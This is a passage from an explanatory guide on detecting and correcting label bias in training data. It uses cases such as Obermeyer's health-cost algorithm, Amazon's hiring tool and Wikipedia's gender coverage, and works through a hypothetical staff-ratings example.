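In the last comparison, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the researchers accounted for which illnesses they had. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

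All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors may also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

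The researchers estimated the size of the problem with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no software could have measured in advance.

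A more realistic test was to change the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
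| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a developer who chose the model that best predicted cost would have picked the most biased one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed conventional tests of validity as a label.

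Doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working to put such a change into use.

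Choosing between labels may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisited this case with a method that compares candidate labels by race, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is another historical case. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the company began the project in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards those terms, but couldn't rule out bias based on others. The tool also favoured verbs more common on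 male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin's sources were five people familiar with the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased against women, the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs.

Dastin's report doesn't describe the label, so this case may not be an example of prejudiced labels, although people often cite it as one. If the tool learned from recruiters' past decisions, it may have learned prejudice from them. If it learned what a typical past applicant looked like, it could have penalised the word "women's" because few applicants were women, even if recruiters had treated every applicant fairly.

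### Stereotypes in text and images

A collection of web pages has no label column to check, so researchers look for stereotypes in the associations between words. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. A word-association test uses it to calculate

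association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.42 to words such as "he" and "brother", and 0.30 to words such as "she" and "sister". Its association is the difference, 0.12, which is on the male side. If the figures for "nurse" are 0.28 and 0.45, its association is −0.17, on the female side. To compare two sets of words, such as science words and art words, a researcher subtracts one set's average association from the other's, then shuffles the words between the sets thousands of times. If the shuffled sets rarely differ by as much as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

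The test can't show whether an association is false. Most nurses are women, so a link between "nurse" and female words partly reflects a fact about the world. To measure distortion, a researcher needs to compare the association with an outside fact.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, chose to study age because US census data show no clear difference between the ages of working women and men. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, associated 3,495 social categories with being male and with being older. The categories included jobs such as cook and roles such as intern. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87, so categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older age. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

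Guilbeault and colleagues analysed about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women were younger than men on average in every collection. Among celebrities whose real ages were available, women on IMDb were 6.5 years younger than men. That gap may accurately reflect an unequal film industry.

Google's images of ordinary occupations are better evidence of distortion. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but in the images the men were older. The researchers could compare ages only by industry, because the census data didn't give age by gender for each occupation.

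The researchers also ran an experiment with 459 Americans. Some searched Google for pictures of occupations, and others searched for unrelated things such as apples. On average, those who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed ages 5.46 years lower for people in it than those who chose a picture of a man. But participants picked their own pictures, so some of this gap reflects what they already believed. The group that searched for unrelated things also guessed lower ages for occupations they thought of as female, by 2.15 years. After adjusting for the occupation and the participant, the researchers estimated that seeing the pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years.

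### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to ask who assigned each label, under what rules and with how much discretion. A supervisor's rating for "leadership potential" leaves more room for prejudice than a blood test does. Low discretion isn't enough, though, since hospital staff had little discretion over how to add up a bill. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* also includes the question of whether the label is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In the diabetes file, for example, a patient who couldn't afford to go back to hospital would count as "not readmitted", just like one who had recovered.

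The next check is to compare the labels of people from different groups who have the same value on a more direct measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. That measure may also be biased, so it helps to use several with different weaknesses, such as diagnoses and laboratory results.

When the label is somebody's opinion, the best comparison may be another opinion from people who don't know the group. Suppose the employer gives assessors 1,000 old applications from each group, and hides the applicant's group in a random half of them:

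| | Group visible | Group hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Group A rated qualified | 40% | 40% |
| Group B rated qualified | 30% | 39% |

Hiding the group raised group B's rate by 9 percentage points and left group A's unchanged. The margin of error for the difference between those two effects is about 8 points either way, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but a smaller test would have been inconclusive. Including group A matters because assessors might be more generous to everyone when they know less about them.

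Hiding an applicant's name doesn't conceal her gender if the application also mentions a women's college. Assessors can also judge only what is in the file, so if managers had given group B's members less interesting work in earlier jobs, their applications would look weaker even to a fair assessor.

Another approach is to submit matched cases that differ only in a name or another group marker. Guilbeault and colleagues did something similar in June 2024, when they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each pairing of 54 occupations with 16 female and 16 male names. They matched the names for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age, since an old-fashioned name could make an applicant seem older regardless of gender. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

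The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés. It gave older applicants higher scores, and the increase with age was larger for men than for women. Among young applicants, though, women scored higher than men. The résumés differed in more than the name, so this part was not a strict matched test. A stricter version would submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

Matched cases test how a person or model judges now, but the people who assigned the old labels may have judged differently. If the labels came from managers who have since left the company, the employer can test only their successors.

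### Clues that remain after the group is deleted

Deleting the column for race or gender does not guarantee a fair model, though developers sometimes assume it does. The health-cost software had no information about race, and its scores were still biased. To find out which other columns reveal the group, a developer can run the classifier test described earlier with the deleted column as the target.

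Some clues to a patient's ethnicity are hard to guess. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of cancer images in which the intensity of the dye on the tissue predicts the patient's ethnicity, because the hospitals used different staining procedures and served different populations. A model trained to diagnose cancer could pick up on this, although the dye has nothing to do with the disease.

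A high score means the information is available, but another model may not use it. Deleting every clue can do harm, because many useful medical features differ between groups. The developer has to check whether each clue is plausibly connected to the outcome, and whether the connection is the same in each group.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets do not record which group each person belongs to. Chen and colleagues list well-known medical datasets, several of which have no public data on race. Those without it include a collection of skin images from 2,056 patients, where differences in skin colour could easily matter, and Heritage Health, which contains records of 172,731 patients.

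If a dataset doesn't record which group people belong to, a developer can't compare labels between groups or check whether other fields hint at group membership. They can still submit matched cases that differ only in the name, because they choose the names themselves. They can also ask a random sample of people in the dataset which group they belong to, though people who have experienced discrimination may be less willing to answer.

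Another option is to guess the group from names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually hide part of the gap. Suppose two groups of equal size have favourable labels at rates of 40% and 30%, and the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each. The apparent rates are

group A: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%

group B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

so a ten-point gap looks like a six-point one. If the errors aren't random, the gap can also look too large. A guess based on address might identify only those members of a minority who live in segregated, poorer areas, and their outcomes may be worse than those of the rest of the group.

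### Which world should the data match?

People disagree about whether a dataset that matches the world as it is can be biased. Suresh and Guttag think it can, so their framework includes historical bias. In their example, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018 were women. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would match that figure, but could also reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag want the people affected to have a say in whether search results should match the figure, and note that Google had changed its results to show more women.

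Matching data to real-world proportions lets other people check the figures. Forecasters also need real proportions, because balanced data would give a poor prediction of how many women will attend a meeting of chief executives. Moving away from real proportions can also introduce distortions. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

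The argument for matching is weaker when a model helps decide who gets something. The Austrian scores could be accurate and still reduce support for people employers were already turning away. The dispute is then about what the service is for, which more data won't settle.

Even people who want the data to match the world have to decide which part of it to match. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write about women, counted 2,135,812 biographies on the English-language Wikipedia on 20 June 2026, of which 20.38% were about women. Martel and Villeneuve's figures, from 2023 and 2024, provide several possible baselines:

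| Baseline | Women's share | Women's biographies on Wikipedia look |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | About 50% | Under-represented |
| 80 other biographical reference works | 14% on average | Over-represented |
| *Encyclopædia Britannica* | 11% | Over-represented |
| Wikipedia's editors, across languages | 13% on average | Over-represented |

None of these comparisons is clearly right. The general population is a poor guide to who could become famous in past centuries, when most careers were closed to women. The other reference works may have overlooked women too. The share of women among editors may help cause the gap in biographies, so matching it wouldn't show that the coverage is fair. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) uses lists of articles that an encyclopedia ought to have and reaches a milder conclusion, but the choice of articles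 for those lists could also be biased.

Comparing a dataset with a narrower population can reverse a finding of under-representation. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of major US research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely in 2024. The shares were 9.36% of women and 7.47% of men, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026). That works out at about 197 women and 278 men. Women therefore had 41% of the biographies, which under-represents them relative to the general population but over-represents them relative to the faculty, which is 36% women.

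Much of the change is due to volunteers. Editors from Women in Red wrote 78 of the study's 163 biographies of women that date from 2015 or later. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 German professors by Spagert, İnal and Wolf, which found that women in science and technology were more likely than men to have a biography on the German Wikipedia, but found no such difference in other fields.

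### Why a gap does not prove prejudice

In the study of biologists, women with biographies had fewer publications and shorter careers than men with biographies. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar suggest that men need a stronger research record to get a biography, but a single standard for everyone could also produce this pattern. For example, if editors wrote about every biologist with at least 50 publications, and more of the men were near the end of long careers, the men with biographies might average 120 publications and the women 80.

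In these data, women make up 47% of assistant professors but only 30% of full professors, so it is more informative to compare people of the same rank. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that 19.42% of female full professors have a biography, compared with 12.66% of male full professors. This gap is wider than the overall one because a smaller share of the women have reached the rank at which biographies are common. It isn't evidence of prejudice against men, because many of the volunteers were deliberately trying to correct an older shortage of biographies of women.

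Gaps between groups in other data can have equally ordinary causes. The groups may have applied to different departments, as at Berkeley, or an earlier decision may have removed different kinds of people from each group before anyone recorded an outcome. Evidence that similar cases were treated differently is a much stronger sign of bias than a gap alone, so blind re-judging and matched cases are worth the effort.

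Records can be biased even when they show no gap between groups, or a gap in the opposite direction from the one expected. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had higher average costs than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they also had more active chronic illnesses, averaging 1.90 compared with 1.20. Their costs were therefore too low for how ill they were, though someone who compared only average costs might have expected the software to favour Black patients.

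## Telling the five apart and deciding what to do

When one group gets the favourable label less often than another, any of the five kinds of bias could be responsible. An earlier decision may have removed the group's strongest members before anyone labelled them (selection). A few strict assessors may have supplied most of the group's labels (activity), or most of the labels may date from after the rules became stricter (system drift). The group's members may work in places where good outcomes are rarer for everyone (omitted variable), or the assessors may be prejudiced (societal). The gap may also be real, or due to chance.

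You often can't tell from the dataset alone which explanation is correct. In the earlier hiring example, managers overlooked 100 of the 400 qualified people in group B. If only 300 had been qualified and the managers had judged everyone correctly, the labels could have been the same. Every count, plot and test on the file would then give the same result in both cases.

Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that, for any training dataset, opposing accounts of what caused what can fit the data equally well. Every measure of bias and every correction therefore relies on assumptions about how the data arose, and they want developers to state those assumptions openly.

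A dispute about chest X-rays shows why this matters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that models trained on three X-ray collections underdiagnosed patients from historically underserved groups, because the models wrongly reported "no finding", meaning no disease, more often for these patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the groups might differ in age, in how common disease was, or in how often doctors had missed it. In one collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women.

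Developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by resampling, reweighting or adjusting the model's threshold. But if doctors missed disease more often in one group, similar images are labeled differently across groups, and the best remedy is to have experts label the images again. The test couldn't distinguish these cases because its images came from random splits of the same collections. A model that had learned the doctors' errors might show no gap, while a fair model could show one by finding disease the doctors missed.

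### One correction, three biases

A common correction is to delete the column that records people's group. Baumann tested this on synthetic data, which made it possible to add one known bias at a time and compare the model's decisions with the truth.

| Bias added | Effect of deleting the group column |
|---|---|
| Past disadvantage lowered one group's skills, and test scores measured those skills accurately | None, because the scores still reflected the disadvantage |
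| Test scores understated one group's skills | Lower accuracy and a new gap between the groups |
| Loan records understated one group's creditworthiness | The bias disappeared |

The correction did harm in the second case because the model needed the group column to learn that a score of 600 in one group means the same as 650 in the other. It worked in the third case because the group could not be inferred from the remaining features, which is rare in real data.

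Another correction makes the model accept the same share of good candidates from each group. This worked as intended in the first case but failed in the third, because it relied on the faulty loan records to identify good borrowers. A developer who checked the result against those records would have thought the model was fair. Baumann notes that past disadvantage and faulty measurement can look very similar in the statistics a developer can see.

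Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, found something similar with real medical images. They altered the images, dropped cases or changed labels for one group, then tested a method that stops a model from using information about the group. Across 660 training runs, some on unaltered data, the method helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the images had been altered, and only if the group was easy to infer from an image. When the group was hard to infer, the method tended to make the model less accurate.

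*How to be fair?* (2024), a theoretical study of label bias and selection bias, advises choosing a correction according to how the bias is likely to have arisen. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise warns against applying corrections without considering why a model performs badly for a group.

### Staff ratings before and after a new form

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to train a model on 10,000 staff ratings to suggest people for promotion. The label is whether a manager gave a "high" rating, and the company changed the rating form midway through collecting the ratings.

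| | Group A: ratings | Group A: high | Group B: ratings | Group B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form | 4,000 | 36% | 1,000 | 32% |
| New form | 2,000 | 18% | 3,000 | 16% |
| Both | 6,000 | 30% | 4,000 | 20% |

The overall gap is 10 percentage points. But high ratings were about half as common on the new form, which managers used for three-quarters of group B's ratings and only a third of group A's. Giving each period half the weight removes this difference:

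group A: 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 18% = 27%

group B: 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 16% = 24%

The gap is now 3 points. The other 7 points came from differences in when managers rated each group. Other reasonable weights give a similar gap, 3.3 points if both groups had group A's timing and 2.5 if both had group B's.

This calculation doesn't prove that the form caused the drop, because a new limit on bonuses in the same month could have had the same effect. The 7 points can still do harm. If the company promoted people on their pooled ratings, group B would lose out because of timing, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to put group B at the same disadvantage.

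The margin of error for the remaining 3 points is about 2 points either way if every rating is independent. Ratings by the same manager probably resemble each other, so the real margin is wider and chance could still explain the 3 points.

It is also unclear whether the new form reduced the gap. The difference fell from 4 points to 2, but group B's rate was eight-ninths of group A's on both forms. A new form can change how much prejudice affects ratings. The Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* describes a home-services platform that replaced five-star ratings with thumbs up or down. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the researchers no longer saw racial gaps in workers' ratings or income after the change, and suggests that the simpler scale left less room for subtle bias. A change like this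 is system drift, but it also alters the amount of societal bias in the records.

### Explaining the other three points

To check for activity bias, the team can count ratings per manager. Suppose three managers wrote 1,000 of group B's 3,000 ratings on the new form, gave 10% of them a "high", and rated nobody in group A. The other managers gave group B a "high" in 380 of 2,000 ratings, or 19%, slightly above group A's 18%. The gap on the new form would then come entirely from those three managers.

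The counts would not show whether those three managers were prejudiced, strict with everyone, or in charge of weaker staff. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), which studies asylum decisions in US immigration courts, explains that the data can't identify a disparity between one decision-maker and their peers without further assumptions. Here, the team would have to assume that the managers had comparable staff.

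Records of site and role can reveal an omitted variable. Suppose that on the old form, office managers rated 38% of each group "high" and warehouse managers rated 28%. If 80% of group A's ratings came from the office, compared with 40% of group B's, the overall rates would be 36% and 32%, as in the table, even though neither site had a gap. The team would still need to ask why so many of group B worked in the warehouse, because adjusting for site would hide any steering of group B into warehouse jobs, just as adjusting for department could hide steering at Berkeley.

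Blind re-rating, as in the earlier test with job applications, can check for prejudice if the assessors all use the same form. Detecting a gap this small takes a lot of re-rating, because even with 1,600 files from each group, the margin of error would be about 3 points.

Selection bias is harder to see because it happened before anyone was hired. If the company has test scores for rejected applicants, it can check whether both groups faced the same standard. Suppose it required a score of 60 from group B but 70 from group A. Group B's staff might then be less skilled on average, which could explain their lower ratings without any prejudice from managers. If group B had faced the higher standard, its staff should have received better ratings than group A's, and the 3-point gap would understate the bias in the ratings.

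Several of these explanations may be true at once, and sometimes the records needed to separate them don't exist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found gaps at several stages of recruitment but couldn't determine how much came from the pool of candidates, the software or the staff. The data didn't include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of records didn't list a gender. Individual reviewers couldn't be compared because information about the analysts' keywords was missing. The audit therefore treats the gaps as signs of possible unfairness, without attributing them to a cause.

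### Which checks to do first

For the staff ratings, a sensible order is:

| Check | Likely cost | What it could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask how the form changed and split the ratings by form | A few hours | Any comparison that mixes the two forms |
| 2. Count ratings per manager | A few hours | Margins of error, and gaps caused by a few managers |
| 3. Add site and role | Several days | Comparisons between people in different jobs |
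| 4. Compare hired and rejected applicants | A week or more | The assumption that both groups faced the same hiring standard |
| 5. Re-rate a sample blind | Several weeks | Trust in the ratings themselves |

The team checks the form first because this takes little effort and a problem there could invalidate every later check. If the team skipped that step, a manager who joined after the change would look strict, with about 17% high ratings compared with 26% in the whole file. Since most of group B's ratings came after the change, the team might then suspect that manager of prejudice. Blind re-rating comes last because it takes the most effort and the earlier checks help the team choose which files to include.

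On the first day, the team should still request any evidence that might soon be lost, even if they won't use it for weeks. The company may be about to delete its records of rejected applicants, or the person who designed the new form may be leaving.

The team can stop investigating once every remaining explanation leads to the same decision. If it would refuse to use the ratings for promotions whether the cause was prejudice or steering people into the warehouse, it can decide without knowing which. It may still want to find the cause so that the company can fix the problem.

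### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense for the staff ratings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | There are too few new-form ratings, or some sites are missing | New ratings repeat any prejudice in the old ones |
| Change the label | A more direct measure of good work exists | The new measure may have its own bias and a shorter history |
| Correct the data | The team knows the cause and roughly how large its effect is | A wrong assumption can make the model worse |
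| Narrow the use | The ratings are good enough for a less risky purpose | People may later use the model for promotions anyway |
| Do not train | The ratings are unreliable and nothing can replace them | Managers may keep using the same ratings without a model |

Improving the labels may matter more than collecting more data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In one dataset, the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model trained on the original data correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap only to 9 points. Changing the label of 20% of the high-earning women to "low" widened it to 21 points,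 about the same as removing every woman.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when 20% of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data can be better than including it, but the evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The undamaged data may also have contained biased labels. Still, as in the lab-technician example, more ratings from the same managers wouldn't fix a problem with how they rate people.

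Correcting the data can work well when the team knows what went wrong. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used records of 856 students with two sets of labels: whether they had passed, and guesses by people whom other researchers had primed to underrate male students. A model trained on the guesses, with a correction for how often the guesses were wrong in each group, predicted the real results better than the other corrections tested. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the models against the biased guesses instead, those other corrections looked better.

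The error rates don't have to be exact. In tests on synthetic data with a 30% chance of label bias, the correction worked best when the researchers assumed 30%, but small errors in that assumption did little harm. The team can estimate the rates from a small sample that has both original and trusted labels, which the company could get through blind re-rating. The team can't reliably learn the rates from the biased labels while training the model, because several different answers may fit equally well.

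Equalizing a model's error rates across groups is riskier when the labels are wrong. In the experiments in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), this correction became worse at recovering the best possible model for the minority group as the gap between the two groups' label error rates grew. Maghool and Ceravolo link 20 countermeasures to types of bias, but such a list is useful only to a team with a good idea of which type its data has.

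The company can already deal with the 7 points, either by training only on new-form ratings, which discards half the file, or by keeping all the ratings and adding the form as a model input. Neither option fixes the remaining 3 points. Until the team has investigated those, it could limit the model to a less risky use, such as forecasting how many high ratings each site will give next year. If the ratings were unfair, the bonuses based on them would be too, but the forecast would still help the company plan for them.

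If the ratings turn out to be badly prejudiced and the company has no better measure, it should not train a model. It should also review how managers decide promotions, since those decisions may rely on the same ratings.

### Recording a finding

A short record prevents the next team from starting again or mistaking an open question for a settled one. It can go with the dataset's datasheet. After the first check, the company's record might be:

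| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | In 10,000 ratings, managers rated group B "high" less often than group A. The form changed midway, and high ratings roughly halved. |
| Size | 10 points overall, or 3 points with half the weight on each form. The margin of error for the 3 points is at least 2 points either way. |
| Rival explanations | Timing accounts for 7 points. Busy managers, site and role, prejudice, hiring standards and chance could each explain some of the other 3. |
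| Decision | Do not pool the two forms without accounting for the change. Do not use a model for promotions until checks 2 to 4 are complete, then decide whether to re-rate files blind. |
| Look again | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the form changes again. |

The record should include both sizes. Someone who saw only the 10 points might blame the managers for all of it, and someone who saw only the 3 might pool the forms again. The team should also keep the explanations it rules out in the record, with the reasons, because a new site or a change in hiring could make them plausible again.
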